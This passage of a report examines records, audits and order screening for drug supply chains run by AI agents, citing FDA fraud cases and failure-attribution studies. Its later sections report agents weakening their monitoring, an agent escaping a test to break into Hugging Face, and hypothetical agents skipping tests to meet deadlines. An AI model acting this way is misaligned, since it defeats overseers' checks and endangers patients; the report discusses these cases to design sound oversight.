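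All these messages need a log that nobody can edit without being detected. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ranks logs by four levels of protection. Logs at the lowest level have no protection. At the second, the system can add entries but not delete or reorder them. At the third, a short fingerprint computed from each entry's contents links it to the next entry, so changing an old entry breaks the links that follow. At the highest level, the system also signs the entries, so an outsider can check them without trusting the system.

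Signing takes very little time. In a test of 1,000 actions, a program that checked each action before an agent took it, then signed a record of it, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action. The test used the team's own software, and the program was more reliable at recording which agent acted than at recording the chain of agents and people behind it. Signing a log later cannot replace this, because it doesn't show that nobody altered the log beforehand. Even a log signed from the start is weak evidence against a sponsor that controls both the signing key and the only copy, since the sponsor could rewrite the log and sign the new version.

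### The attestation scheme and the certificate of analysis

When agent A hires B and B hires C, A may have no contract with C and no way to see its work. Tomašev and colleagues propose that B monitor C and send A a signed summary of C's performance. In their example, the summary includes a quality score of 0.87 and the computing time C used. A then has to judge only whether B is a competent monitor, and might rely on an independent body's certification of B's methods to do so. B answers to A for the whole task, including C's share, though contracts can also set points where liability stops.

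This closely resembles the paperwork for the Panama syrup, where the Chinese factory was C, the trader Fortune Way was B, and the next trader, Rasfer, was A. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that B may not want to reveal its supplier to its client, and the traders removed the factory's name for the same reason. If A accepts only B's summary, that summary can leave out C just as the Panama certificate left out the factory, even though it has a better signature.

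For finished work, they describe a stricter version in which B also hands over C's own signed statement. Under this version, Fortune Way could not have replaced the factory's name with its own without invalidating the factory's signature, and Rasfer could have asked why the original was missing. If every trader had passed on the original statement, the factory's name would have reached Panama. But the buyers would have had to insist on this, and the traders had good commercial reasons to refuse.

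Even the stricter version cannot show that a statement is true. A signature proves only who made the statement and that nobody has changed it since. The factory could have signed its figure of 99.5 percent purity without testing anything, and the signature would still have been valid. Signing does make a statement harder to disown, which should encourage care in a firm that expects to still be in business if the work is investigated.

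As a partial answer, Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent should delegate a task only if somebody can verify the result precisely. If nobody can, the agent should divide the task into smaller parts until somebody can. For computer code, this may mean running automatic tests. An agent that followed this rule when buying glycerin would order an independent test of the drums along with the glycerin.

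The RAILS protocol applies a similar idea to payments. It grades each piece of evidence, and the parties agree in advance on the lowest grade that can justify a payment. A sponsor could decide that a seller's certificate grades too low but that a result from a laboratory the seller does not pay is sufficient. The trader would then not be paid until someone had tested the barrels. This would work only if the sponsor set the standard sensibly, and a small sponsor in a hurry might not.

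### Measuring how much of the chain survives

Nian and colleagues define two measures of how well a record supports attribution. Both start with the true chain of responsibility for an action, listed from whoever carried it out back to whoever first requested it. An auditor then tries to reconstruct the chain from the record in the same order and stops at the first missing link.

Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions for which the auditor recovers the full chain. If contractors carried out 40 physical actions for the migraine project and the auditor recovers the full chain for 28 of them, attribution completeness is 28 ÷ 40 = 0.70.

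Attribution chain depth is the average number of links the auditor recovers per chain. Suppose each of the 40 chains has five links: a technician, a laboratory, a purchasing agent, the coordinating agent and the sponsor's manager. The auditor recovers all five links for 28 chains, three for another eight and one for the last four. The depth is (28 × 5 + 8 × 3 + 4 × 1) ÷ 40 = 4.2.

A high average depth can be misleading. If all 40 chains broke just before the manager, the depth would still be 4.0, but completeness would be zero and nobody would know who had authorized any of the work.

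The count starts with whoever did the work, so the auditor recovers no links if the laboratory passed a job to a subcontractor it never named. This is true even if the log holds every message between the manager and the laboratory. That result seems harsh, because such a log could still help hold the sponsor accountable, but it reflects the problem facing someone who needs to find the source of contamination.

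A score of 0.70 is only a rough guide. The measures count every action equally, so the 12 incomplete chains could all involve the same dubious broker without changing the score. They cover people and software but not materials, so a project could score a perfect 1.0 even if nobody knew where its glycerin came from. Calculating them also requires knowing the true chains, which is possible in a trial run but often not in a real investigation.

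### Finding the step that went wrong

A complete log can contain thousands of entries, and somebody has to find the one that caused the result. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measures how well AI models do this. Its dataset, Who&When, contains failures from 127 systems in which several agents worked together. For each failure, the task is to find the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

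Both people and AI models found it difficult to identify the agent and step responsible for a failure. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling 184 failures, and each was unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels. They settled the doubtful cases by discussion. The best results for AI models were 53.5 percent accuracy in naming the responsible agent and 14.2 percent in finding the step.

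Models have improved a great deal since then, but more for some kinds of failure than others. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports results on the original collection. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to compare log entries and pick the most likely cause of the failure. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) tested five leading models on logs with varying amounts of detail.

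| Study | Failures tested | Correct step found |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Natural | 14.2% |
| *Adaptive Influence Graphs*, August 2026 | Natural, in teams of agents that software had assembled | 55.2% |
| | Natural, in a system that people had designed | 29.3% |
| Zhu and Pu, August 2026 | Artificial, full logs | 33.8–97.2% |
| | Artificial, logs reduced to basic data | At most 0.5% |
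| | Natural, full logs | 9.6–24.3% |
| Duan and colleagues, November 2026 | Artificial | 90.9% |
| | Natural, two collections | 27.1% and 37.5% |

The artificial failures are easier to label reliably but probably also easier to solve. According to *ReCast* (2026), researchers made the ones that Duan's team used by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the result if the run then failed. The inserted error is the definite right answer, whereas natural failures often involve several mistakes that build on one another. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cautions that some researchers doubt that a single step is to blame in many failures, and that a method can score well merely by learning where in a log the labelled step tends to be. When Duan's team tried their program on agent software that it had not been trained on, it found the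 right step in 49.0 percent of runs, while always choosing the last step would have scored 49.4 percent.

The results from Zhu and Pu matter most for deciding what to log. In their artificial failures, an agent chose a valid reference to the wrong record, and every later step worked as intended on that record. With logs limited to basic data, including two versions based on common industry standards, the models detected almost every failure but almost never found its origin. When Zhu and Pu removed only the agent's choice from an otherwise full log, no model found the origin, and in 98 percent of those cases the models picked the later step where the software looked up the reference. In a drug chain, this would be like blaming the factory that correctly filled a mistaken order.

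Pharmaceutical Online's *You Can't CAPA What You Can't Locate* gives a drug-industry example of the same kind of mistake. (CAPA is short for corrective and preventive action.) An AI agent reviewing a batch record compares a result with the limit in a current, approved document, but the document is for a different strength of the product. The result is within that limit, so the agent does not flag the record, and the quality staff approve it. A log entry stating that the agent checked the batch would be accurate but of little use to an investigator, who needs to know which document the agent used.

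A detailed log can also create false confidence. Zhu and Pu included cases in which two different origins produced identical visible evidence, so the correct answer was that nobody could tell. When the logs in these cases were detailed, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named a culprit every time. Claude Opus 5 did so in 12.5 percent of cases, and never when told to rule out the alternatives first. A sponsor that relied on a model prone to this error might accuse an innocent laboratory.

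For now, a model's answer is better treated as a lead than as a finding. On one collection of natural failures, the right step was among the three that Duan's program ranked likeliest 78 percent of the time, which would save an investigator a lot of reading. All these studies involve software, where researchers can sometimes correct a step and run the task again. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) provides the means to do this for each of its failures. Investigators can't do the same with physical work, such as rerunning the production of a batch of cough syrup from the moment the barrels arrived.

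### The Panama syrup with an agent as the buyer

Suppose the Panamanian government laboratory had used a coordinating agent to buy its glycerin, and every other party had acted as it really did. The agent orders from the importer, Medicom, and receives a certificate that carries Rasfer's logo, lists the purity as 99.5 percent and does not name the manufacturer.

The laboratory has given the agent a rule that the manufacturer must have permission to make drug ingredients. Nian and colleagues distinguish between records that show the buyer complied with a rule, records that show it did not, and records that lack the information needed to decide. Without the manufacturer's name, nobody can decide from the record whether the buyer complied, no matter how much else is in the log. A busy clerk might have filed the certificate despite the missing name, but the agent could hold the order and ask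 Medicom for the original.

The traders might refuse the agent's request, since Rasfer later maintained that Fortune Way had never told it who made the syrup. A recorded refusal would still be useful, because a laboratory that went ahead after one could hardly claim ignorance. If the traders did hand over their documents, the agent could compare them in seconds and find the same test result under three companies' names, a changed expiry date and the unexplained letters "TD", which stood for the Chinese word for "substitute".

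| What the agent's log would contain | What it would not contain |
|---|---|
| The order, its date and the person who authorized it | The contents of the 46 barrels |
| The price the laboratory paid | The prices the traders paid one another, unless they disclosed them |
| Every certificate the agent received and the changes between versions | Whether anyone had run a test to get the figure of 99.5 percent |
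| The agent's questions about "TD" and the replies | Whether the replies were true |
| The delivery date and barrel numbers | Whether anyone had swapped the contents on the way |

An agent with authority to reject incomplete certificates would probably have refused this shipment, because the paperwork was so poor. It would have had more trouble with the licences and laboratory reports that Wang Guiping forged to sell the same poison in China. Careful forgeries could have passed every comparison. The log would then match the documents but wrongly describe the barrels as pure glycerin.

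### Connecting the log to the drum

Testing a barrel is the surest way to find out what is in it. The test has to check for the likely poison as well as for glycerin, and since 2009 the US Pharmacopeia's identity test for glycerin has included a limit on diethylene glycol. The laboratory should not depend on the seller for its fee, and someone should sample every barrel, because one clean barrel doesn't show that the other 45 are clean. An agent could order the tests automatically and withhold permission to use a barrel until it received a result marked with that barrel's number. As the heparin case showed, testing protects patients only from adulterants that the test can detect.

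If a manufacturer keeps a sealed sample of every delivery, investigators who cannot repeat the manufacturing can still test the material for something nobody suspected at the time, as firms did with their stored crude heparin. US rules require manufacturers to keep samples of active ingredients and finished drugs, but glycerin in a syrup is normally an inactive ingredient, so a sponsor would have to ask for those samples in the contract. Testing retained samples comes too late for patients who have already taken the drug.

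Staff can also alter a result after a proper test. To make this harder, an instrument could sign its data as it takes the measurement, adding the time, its serial number and the date of its last calibration. Changing a figure later would invalidate the signature. However, a valid signature would not show that the instrument had measured the right thing. A signing machine would have produced valid signatures for all of GVK's suspect heart traces, even if they came from one person. Somebody independent still has to confirm that the sample in the machine came from the right barrel or the right patient.

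The instrument may also be wrong. Yang and colleagues describe how an incubator that has drifted out of calibration can report the intended temperature or gas level while the actual conditions differ. It raises no error, and the problem can spread unnoticed through many experiments. People in the room might notice a leak or an odd smell, but a remote customer has only the data. The Michigan software therefore keeps a current record of each instrument's condition, including its calibration, and checks it before a step begins. That record could help investigators tell whether the batch or the measurement was at fault.

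### What complete records could improve

Much of the damage in the earlier cases occurred because nobody compared existing records. For example, matching the application numbers to the plant's name, a trivial task for software, would have exposed the FDA chemist's mistake over Changzhou SPL. An agent could check every order, certificate and delivery in the same way, including the hundreds of routine ones that no project manager has time to read closely.

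An agent's log could also record decisions that people tend not to write down. If an agent had drawn up the list of doctors for the Ketek study, its log could contain the names it considered, the information it had about each and the person who approved the list. The agent's stated reasons might not be its real ones, but the log would still contain the inputs and the choice. Each entry takes only a few milliseconds to record, so there is little excuse for leaving these decisions out.

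Recalls would probably also be faster. If a batch of polymer were contaminated, the agent could list every batch of tablets that contained it and the orders that led to them. The package-level records would then show which pharmacies had received the tablets. People can do this now, but they may have to ask each firm for its records and match different numbering systems by hand while patients continue to take the drug.

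These advantages are substantial and do not require an especially intelligent agent. A well-designed ordering system without AI could provide some of them. The agent adds the ability to read documents in many formats and languages, notice when two of them conflict, and write to the supplier about it.

### Work that stays outside the log

The records are complete only for the firms that take part. A laboratory may use the sponsor's ordering system and then send a difficult sample to another laboratory by courier, with a handwritten label. The agent will receive a result from the first laboratory and may never learn that the second was involved. Nian and colleagues treat this as normal when several parties work together and each has only part of the record, and they consider combining the parts into one reliable account an unsolved problem. They have also tested a way to identify which agent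 wrote a text by hiding a statistical pattern in its wording, but this method cannot identify who did physical work, such as filling a barrel.

A sponsor can require contractors to name their subcontractors, but this again raises the problem of trade secrecy, because a broker that reveals its source may lose the customer. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a trusted service that would confirm a contractor's progress without revealing everything about it. A similar service could hold manufacturers' names, check their licences and release the names to investigators if a product had to be recalled. This would protect brokers' business in ordinary times and probably satisfy most honest brokers. But tracing would then depend on one more organization's attestation, and somebody would have to check that organization as well as the logs.

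Cryptography can help protect recipes. A zero-knowledge proof allows a contractor to show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the underlying data. A manufacturer could use one to prove that its recorded temperatures stayed within the agreed limits while keeping the temperatures secret. But the proof would cover only the figures used in the calculation, so it would not reveal a faulty thermometer or an invented reading.

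Small corrections by people trying to help may be the hardest changes to get recorded. A technician who adds a little more solvent because a powder won't dissolve may not think the change worth reporting. The accounts of GPT-5's "negative" water show how quickly it can become unclear who changed an order. Even when the log does include a human intervention, Solozobov accepts that the entry alone cannot show whether the person made a considered judgement or just ticked a box.

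Some corrections would be recorded automatically if scales and pumps reported the amounts they actually dispensed. The sponsor depends on people to write down the rest. They are more likely to do so if a note takes 10 seconds and carries no penalty than if every note stops production and starts an inquiry.

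## Auditing contractors and the agent that hires them

A record can be complete but false, so someone has to compare it with the work it describes. Drug companies and regulators do this through audits and inspections. If an AI agent commissions the work, someone also has to check the agent.

### Who can look at what

To find out whether its contract manufacturer cleans equipment properly, the sponsor of the migraine tablet can send its own staff, read an outside auditor's report or rely on a government inspection.

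| Check | Who usually chooses and pays | What the auditor can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor's audit | The sponsor | Whatever the contract allows, mainly work on the sponsor's own product | Other customers' records, and suppliers that have no contract with the sponsor |
| Paid third-party audit | Often the manufacturer, which shows the report to its customers | The manufacturer's general systems, within an agreed scope | Anything outside that scope |
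| Government inspection | The government | Records for any product the regulator oversees, and data that other companies have submitted to it | What happens between visits, which may be years apart |

A manufacturer with 40 customers prefers one outside audit to 40 separate visits, but the outside auditor then depends on the manufacturer for its next job. A sponsor's own auditors don't have that problem. However, they see only part of the plant, and the sponsor may need the plant too much to act on their findings, as happened with Emergent. Inspectors can see the most and block sales, but they have less power over suppliers further up the chain, as the heparin investigation showed.

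### Changing who pays the auditor

The best evidence on paid auditors comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants must submit an audit every year. The plants chose and paid their own auditors. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit, but taking all the required measurements at a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

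Under the existing rules, an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for a false report. Even so, 29 percent of the audit readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit, often by a small margin.

The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For about half of them, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

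Auditors working under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report a false pass. Firms that audited plants under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest auditors. Plants under the new rules also cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. Those plants risked the most from an honest report, because the regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity and kept its harshest penalties for the worst offenders.

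Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would continue to win business despite the repeat measurements.

The results may not fully apply to drugs, because nobody can retake most measurements from a clinical trial, whereas an engineer can measure the smoke from a chimney again 10 days later. The reform also nearly doubled the price of an audit. Still, sponsors that share a laboratory could copy much of the reform by paying into a common fund that assigns the auditors and has a second team recheck some of their work. The laboratory would have to agree, and might do so only if enough of its customers insisted.

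### Government inspections of foreign plants

Inspectors don't depend on the plant for their pay, but there are too few of them. FDA carried out 621 foreign and 444 domestic drug inspections in fiscal year 2023, 36 percent fewer than in 2019, according to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024). More than 4,000 plants were subject to inspection, so FDA could have reached only about a quarter of them that year. It ranks plants by risk to decide which to visit, which is sensible but requires accurate information about each plant. FDA lacked that information when it confused the heparin plant with another one.

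Foreign plants made up 58 percent of the plants registered with FDA and received 58 percent of the inspections, so FDA inspected them as often as American ones. That is an improvement on 2008, when FDA was inspecting only about 10 percent of foreign drug makers a year, according to Wechsler.

The visits differ more. In January 2022, GAO reported that FDA almost never announced domestic inspections but generally announced foreign ones, up to 12 weeks ahead. Foreign plants often supplied the translator too. Advance notice gives a plant time to clean up, and an inspector who relies on the plant's translator may not learn what a worker actually said.

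The FDA has been trying to change this. Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA's inspections of foreign drug manufacturers remain challenged* reports that by May 2024 the agency was running pilot programs with unannounced foreign visits and independent interpreters, and that in January 2025 it was still evaluating interim results from the unannounced visits. The agency made more unannounced drug inspections in China and India in fiscal year 2026 than in the year before, according to RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026*.

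Staffing limits how much FDA can inspect. The vacancy rate for drug inspectors rose from 9 percent in November 2021 to 16 percent in June 2024, according to GAO's *Overseeing Food and Drug Safety is Getting Harder at FDA* (2026), and a new inspector may need two or three years of training. In March 2025 the government proposed cutting about 3,500 FDA jobs. One response has been a pilot program of one-day inspections. In *Cyclospora outbreak followed years of declining FDA foreign inspections* (Perrone, 2026), an article mainly about food, former FDA officials said these are no substitute for traditional inspections, which can take a week or more to document serious problems.

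Distance may affect quality even when the law and the regulator are the same. *Quality risk in offshore manufacturing* (Gray, Roth and Leiblein, 2011) compared drug plants in Puerto Rico with plants that the same companies ran on the US mainland. Quality risk, estimated from FDA inspection results, was higher on average in Puerto Rico. The FDA regulates both places, so weaker rules cannot explain the difference. Companies may find it harder to pass on know-how to a distant plant and to monitor it. A sponsor whose agent finds a cheap manufacturer on another continent would face the same difficulty, probably without owning the plant.

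### How Panexcell's data gave it away

In the same week of November 2019, the FDA inspected two Indian contract research organizations, Panexcell and Synchron, which ran bioequivalence studies for generic drug makers. It later rejected every study it had received from either company, largely because of patterns in the data.

The FDA's letter to Panexcell describes a study with 24 volunteers. The generic's peak blood level averaged 71.26 percent of the original's among the first 12 volunteers and 141.80 percent among the last 12. The usual test requires the whole margin of error around the ratio to lie between 80 and 125 percent, so each half of the study failed badly. The full study passed because the two errors cancelled out, giving a combined ratio of 100.52 percent (the square root of 71.26 × 141.80).

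A volunteer's place in the list should not affect how the body absorbs a drug. In another study, several pairs of volunteers had almost identical drug levels at successive time points, although levels normally differ from person to person. The FDA suspected that someone had substituted samples or falsified the results, and then found one or both patterns in 11 more studies.

Panexcell replied that its investigations had found no errors and that the drug in the first study was known to vary a lot between people. FDA answered that high variation should make two neat groups less likely. For the studies with matching pairs, Panexcell removed the suspicious volunteers and showed that the remaining data still passed. This didn't address the problem, because FDA had no reason to trust the remaining data either.

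Earlier checks had not exposed the problem. *Impact Assessment of FDA's Data Integrity Notifications to Sponsors* (Tampal, 2023) reports that some sponsors objected that past FDA inspections had raised no concerns and that their own investigations or third-party audits had found nothing, although FDA had found anomalies in the same applications. After the 2019 inspection of one of the two sites, inspectors did not issue the form on which they normally list their objections.

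### Software that looks for false data

FDA has a program called DABERS (Data Anomalies in BioEquivalence R Shiny) to help find such patterns. A study with 24 volunteers contains 276 possible pairs, which is too many for a busy reviewer to compare by eye, though a computer can do it easily. Tampal credits the Panexcell and Synchron findings to the inspections and to analysis by FDA's assessors, but does not say whether the assessors used DABERS.

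The results need interpretation. *Data Manipulation in Bioequivalence* (Schütz, 2024) quotes FDA's admission that there are no practical guidelines on how similar two people's results can be before they stop being credible. It adds that if a laboratory tests volunteers in separate groups, the groups can differ by chance. Software can therefore give FDA a reason to ask questions, but the evidence needed to answer them may be at the laboratory. *Data Integrity and Data Quality Issues in Abbreviated New Drug Applications* (Ren, 2026) describes a case in which inspectors found a notebook listing the pairs of volunteers with nearly identical results. According to FDA slides on what may be the same case, the notebook was in the freezer room.

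FDA can also make comparisons that no sponsor can. In another of Ren's cases, two companies' applications contained nearly identical measurements from the same laboratory, but each company had only its own data. An AI agent that worked for many sponsors might notice such a match, but its customers would probably forbid it to compare their confidential data.

A sponsor can still analyse its own studies. Schütz advises companies to get the full data from the laboratory and test them before applying for approval, and standalone programs can do this. An agent could run one on every study, which would be an improvement for a company of five people with no statistician.

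Similar methods work in larger trials. *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring* describes a retrospective test on a trial where one investigator had committed fraud. The software picked out that investigator's centre because its data did not fit those from the other centres, and could have done so early in the trial. The researchers used clean data, which made the task easier. Such software might have suited the Ketek study, which had suspiciously similar blood results, although PPD's monitors noticed the similarity without it.

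### What happened to the sponsors

In September 2021, FDA told sponsors to repeat, at a different laboratory, any essential study that Panexcell or Synchron had run (*Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies*). Sponsors had 30 days to submit a plan or withdraw the product (FDA, *Questions and Answers Regarding Data Integrity Violations*). The generics stayed on sale in the meantime, but FDA no longer rated them as equivalent to the originals, so it did not recommend that pharmacists substitute them automatically. Between 100 and 200 applications were affected, according to Citeline's *More Than 100 Applications Lost Equivalence Rating Thanks To Allegedly Falsified Data*.

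Some sponsors wanted another laboratory to retest the stored blood samples, which would have been much cheaper than a new study. FDA refused because the CROs that had created false data had also stored the samples. It also refused to make exceptions for drugs with a large market share. Tampal reports that many products lost sales and companies withdrew a substantial number, some because the generic turned out not to match the original. FDA found no drug shortages and no sign that patients had been harmed.

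As with GVK and Synapse, companies that had bought the studies bore much of the cost. FDA made its announcement nearly two years after the inspections, and the suspect studies were done even earlier.

### Three days on site or 250 batch records

A site visit and a records check can have very different chances of finding a fault. Suppose workers at the tablet plant skip a cleaning step on 10 percent of days, and an auditor present on such a day always notices. The chance that a three-day visit includes no such day is 0.9³, or 0.729, so the auditor catches the fault about 27 percent of the time.

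Suppose the plant made 250 batches that year and the skipped cleaning affected 25 of them. An agent that reads all 250 batch records is much worse than the auditor at recognizing any single case, with a 0.2 probability of flagging each affected batch, but it has 25 chances to flag one. The chance that it misses all 25 is 0.8²⁵, or about 0.4 percent, so it flags at least one about 99.6 percent of the time.

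Both figures assume independence. For the visit, this means that skipping the step on Monday doesn't change the chance of skipping it on Tuesday. If skipped steps come in long spells, perhaps whenever a certain supervisor is on duty, auditing three days in a row is little better than auditing one, and the chance of seeing a skipped step falls towards 10 percent. The calculation also assumes that workers behave normally while the auditor is there. If advance notice leads them to skip the step half as often during the visit, the chance falls to about 14 percent.

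For the records, independence means that missing one affected record does not make the agent more likely to miss the next. This assumption is much riskier, because the same people often fill in all the records in the same way. If they tick the cleaning box whether or not they have cleaned, the agent cannot tell the 25 bad records from the 225 good ones, and the 99.6 percent falls to zero.

It may also be unclear whether the agent can recognize a particular kind of falsification at all. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that it can, in which case it would recognize the falsification in every bad record. The chance that it flags the falsification is then 20 percent, whether there are 25 bad records or 25,000.

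Panexcell's data contained patterns that a computer could find, but other fabricated data may not. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* warns that invented patient data can be statistically plausible and escape automatic flagging. Schütz expects an arms race in which laboratories learn to fool the software. Such forgery would not lower the 27 percent chance from the site visit, because the auditor watches the cleaning instead of reading about it.

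The agent will also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of the good records, it will produce about two false flags alongside five true ones, and somebody has to find out which are which. Evidence from sources other than the workers' own records would help. For example, if cleaning a mixer takes 300 litres of water, the water meter should show it.

### Keeping the agent's records out of its reach

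An auditor who checks a coordinating agent has to look for things it failed to order. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) gives the example of an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could make the simulation finish by dropping the diagnostic that had revealed the problem. Similarly, an agent under pressure to release a batch of tablets by Friday might leave an impurity test out of its order. The laboratory would run every test ordered and issue a truthful certificate. To catch the omission, the auditor would have to compare the order with the specification that the sponsor's quality unit approved.

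The auditor also needs the original order. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to watch them, which is a good reason to keep an agent's records where the agent cannot change them. The simplest way is to copy each entry, as the agent makes it, to storage the agent has no permission to edit.

It is harder to decide who should control the copy. After an accident, the sponsor or the firm that sells the agent might want to lose it. As with signed logs, a single copy held by an interested party is weak evidence. Contractors could help by keeping every order they receive, as brokers of active ingredients already do with purchase orders. An investigator could then compare the sponsor's version with the laboratory's. The orders would not show the agent's internal steps, such as which suppliers it rejected, so an outside custodian would need to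 hold those records. The sponsor would have to pay the custodian and trust it with commercial secrets.

### Who should check the agent

DeBardeleben argues that the process that proposes an action should not be its only approver and auditor. Part of his reasoning is that the risk of losing a job or a profession helps deter an employee from hiding a fault, but an AI agent has no career to lose. Its developers can retrain it or shut it down afterwards, but he regards this as engineering feedback, which does not deter the agent when it acts.

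The firm that sells the agent is in some ways the best qualified to check it, because it knows how the agent works and can see failures across many customers. But it loses sales if it reports that the agent is unreliable, much as an auditor in Gujarat risked losing a client. A sponsor could reasonably use the seller's tests to decide whether an agent is worth trying, but should have someone else check it before giving it authority over materials that patients will take. Under the Gujarat design, someone other than the seller would pay that tester a fixed fee, and a second tester would repeat part of the work.

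Another AI model could do much of the routine checking. Suppose one reviewing model misses 10 percent of an agent's bad orders. If a second also misses 10 percent, and its errors are independent of the first's, only 1 percent get past both (0.1 × 0.1). If the second is the same model with the same instructions, it will probably miss most of the same orders, and close to 10 percent could still get past both. An agent that reviews its own orders has the same problem.

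Buying the second model from a different company may help less than it seems. When the models that Zhu and Pu tested all lacked the same piece of evidence, they nearly always attributed the failure to the same wrong step. A reviewer should therefore also get different evidence, such as the laboratory's raw data instead of the first model's summary.

### How much people can review

People can check more independently, but they cannot read everything, as with GPT-5's thousands of recipes. DeBardeleben describes a July 2026 incident in which an AI agent escaped from an OpenAI test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agent had taken over several days.

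A sponsor therefore has to choose what people review. DeBardeleben suggests that controls should depend on how much an agent can change and how hard the change is to undo. Ordering a second humidity test is cheap and harmless, so a person could check a small share of such orders. The same person might have to approve every new supplier, every change to a specification and any test that uses up the last of a sample. The quality unit already has to decide whether to release a batch to patients.

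Reviewers with a manageable workload can still miss errors if the agent is usually right. In *The Human Role In An AI-Dominated Pharma Landscape*, Brice Dreamer and Andy Greenberg of the consultancy Eliquent Life Sciences told O'Connell that reviewers put less effort into checking a tool after a long run of correct answers. Dreamer considers a correction rate that drops to zero and a sudden fall in review time to be warning signs. Either could mean that the tool has improved or that people have stopped checking.

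Planting errors is one way to test whether a reviewer catches them. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A sponsor could put 20 false certificates a month among the genuine ones and remove them before anyone acted on them. If the reviewer caught 12, about 40 percent of such errors would probably be getting through. The same test would work on an AI reviewer, though it would measure only the kinds of error that somebody had thought to plant.

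## Detecting dangerous or illicit orders

Audits are better at finding bad work than at dealing with orders that a contractor filled correctly but should have refused, because a customer who wanted something dangerous will not return it after a recall. Suppliers have to catch such orders before shipping them.

### What the customer wants, and who the customer is

Makers of synthetic DNA have given more thought to detecting dangerous orders than most suppliers have. Scientists send them genetic sequences, and they build and ship the DNA. Most orders are harmless, but a few match parts of a dangerous virus or the gene for a toxin. Gammack, who runs the DNA maker Ansa Biotechnologies, writes in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that suppliers usually compare each sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a match, they look into the customer, the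 institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

Checking what a customer orders is rarely enough, because a vaccine developer may need the same DNA sequence as an attacker. Customer screening, which checks who is ordering and why, is less developed than screening of the order itself. Gammack says it can come down to subjective judgement. *AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders* (2026) found the customer side of a recent proposal for enforceable standards "a bit undercooked".

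Both checks also assume the order itself contains a clue, but it may not if the contractor sees only one piece of a project. One plant could make an intermediate chemical, a laboratory could measure its purity and another firm could fill the capsules, each doing blameless work on a drug none of them would knowingly make. By Thompson's standard, whether their ignorance excuses them depends on how many questions they should have asked.

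### The MIT test

In a 2023 test published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, Edison, Toner and Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered DNA from the 1918 influenza virus in the name of an invented organization with no laboratory. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped, and together their parcels held enough DNA to reconstruct the virus's genome. According to *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026), the 36 included 12 of the 13 suppliers that belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members agree to screen both orders and customers.

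This happened because no supplier could see what orders the others had received. A company could follow its own procedure correctly and still contribute to a set of parcels that nobody should have been able to buy. The suppliers remain partly responsible, because a closer check of the customer would have shown that the organization did not exist.

Some people reasonably object that a box of DNA is a long way from a virus. The remaining laboratory work takes skill, equipment and time, and the test did not measure whether anyone without them could do it. Esvelt replies in *It shouldn’t be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments* that the genome sequences of pandemic viruses and the laboratory protocols are already public. That doesn't give anyone practical skill, but it does leave the purchase of the DNA as one of the few steps where an outsider could intervene.

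The orders are also more than three years old, and major suppliers have since updated their screening software, though the updates may not go far enough. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, a June 2026 roadmap, mentions that its authors had a short fragment of the Ebola genome delivered to their coworking office in 2025, and that nobody asked them anything. This was a single harmless fragment, so it doesn't show how often screening fails.

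### Painkillers and the missing total

Companies that sell controlled medicines, such as opioid painkillers, face a similar problem. Since the early 1970s, US rules have required distributors to report suspicious orders to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The regulation lists three warning signs: unusual size, unusual frequency, and substantial departure from the normal pattern.

A distributor can apply these tests only to the sales it knows about. Suppose five distributors each sell a pharmacy 20,000 pills a month. Each might think this was normal for a busy pharmacy, but the combined 100,000 would justify a visit. The DEA could add up the figures because manufacturers and distributors report their opioid sales to its ARCOS database (the Automation of Reports and Consolidated Orders System), but the distributors could not see one another's reports.

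Congress changed this in October 2018 with the SUPPORT for Patients and Communities Act. The DEA must now tell manufacturers and distributors, at least once a quarter, how many distributors supply a given pharmacy and the total amount of each opioid the pharmacy receives. The figures don't name the other distributors. A company that fails to review them can face a penalty, so it can no longer excuse itself by saying it didn't know the totals.

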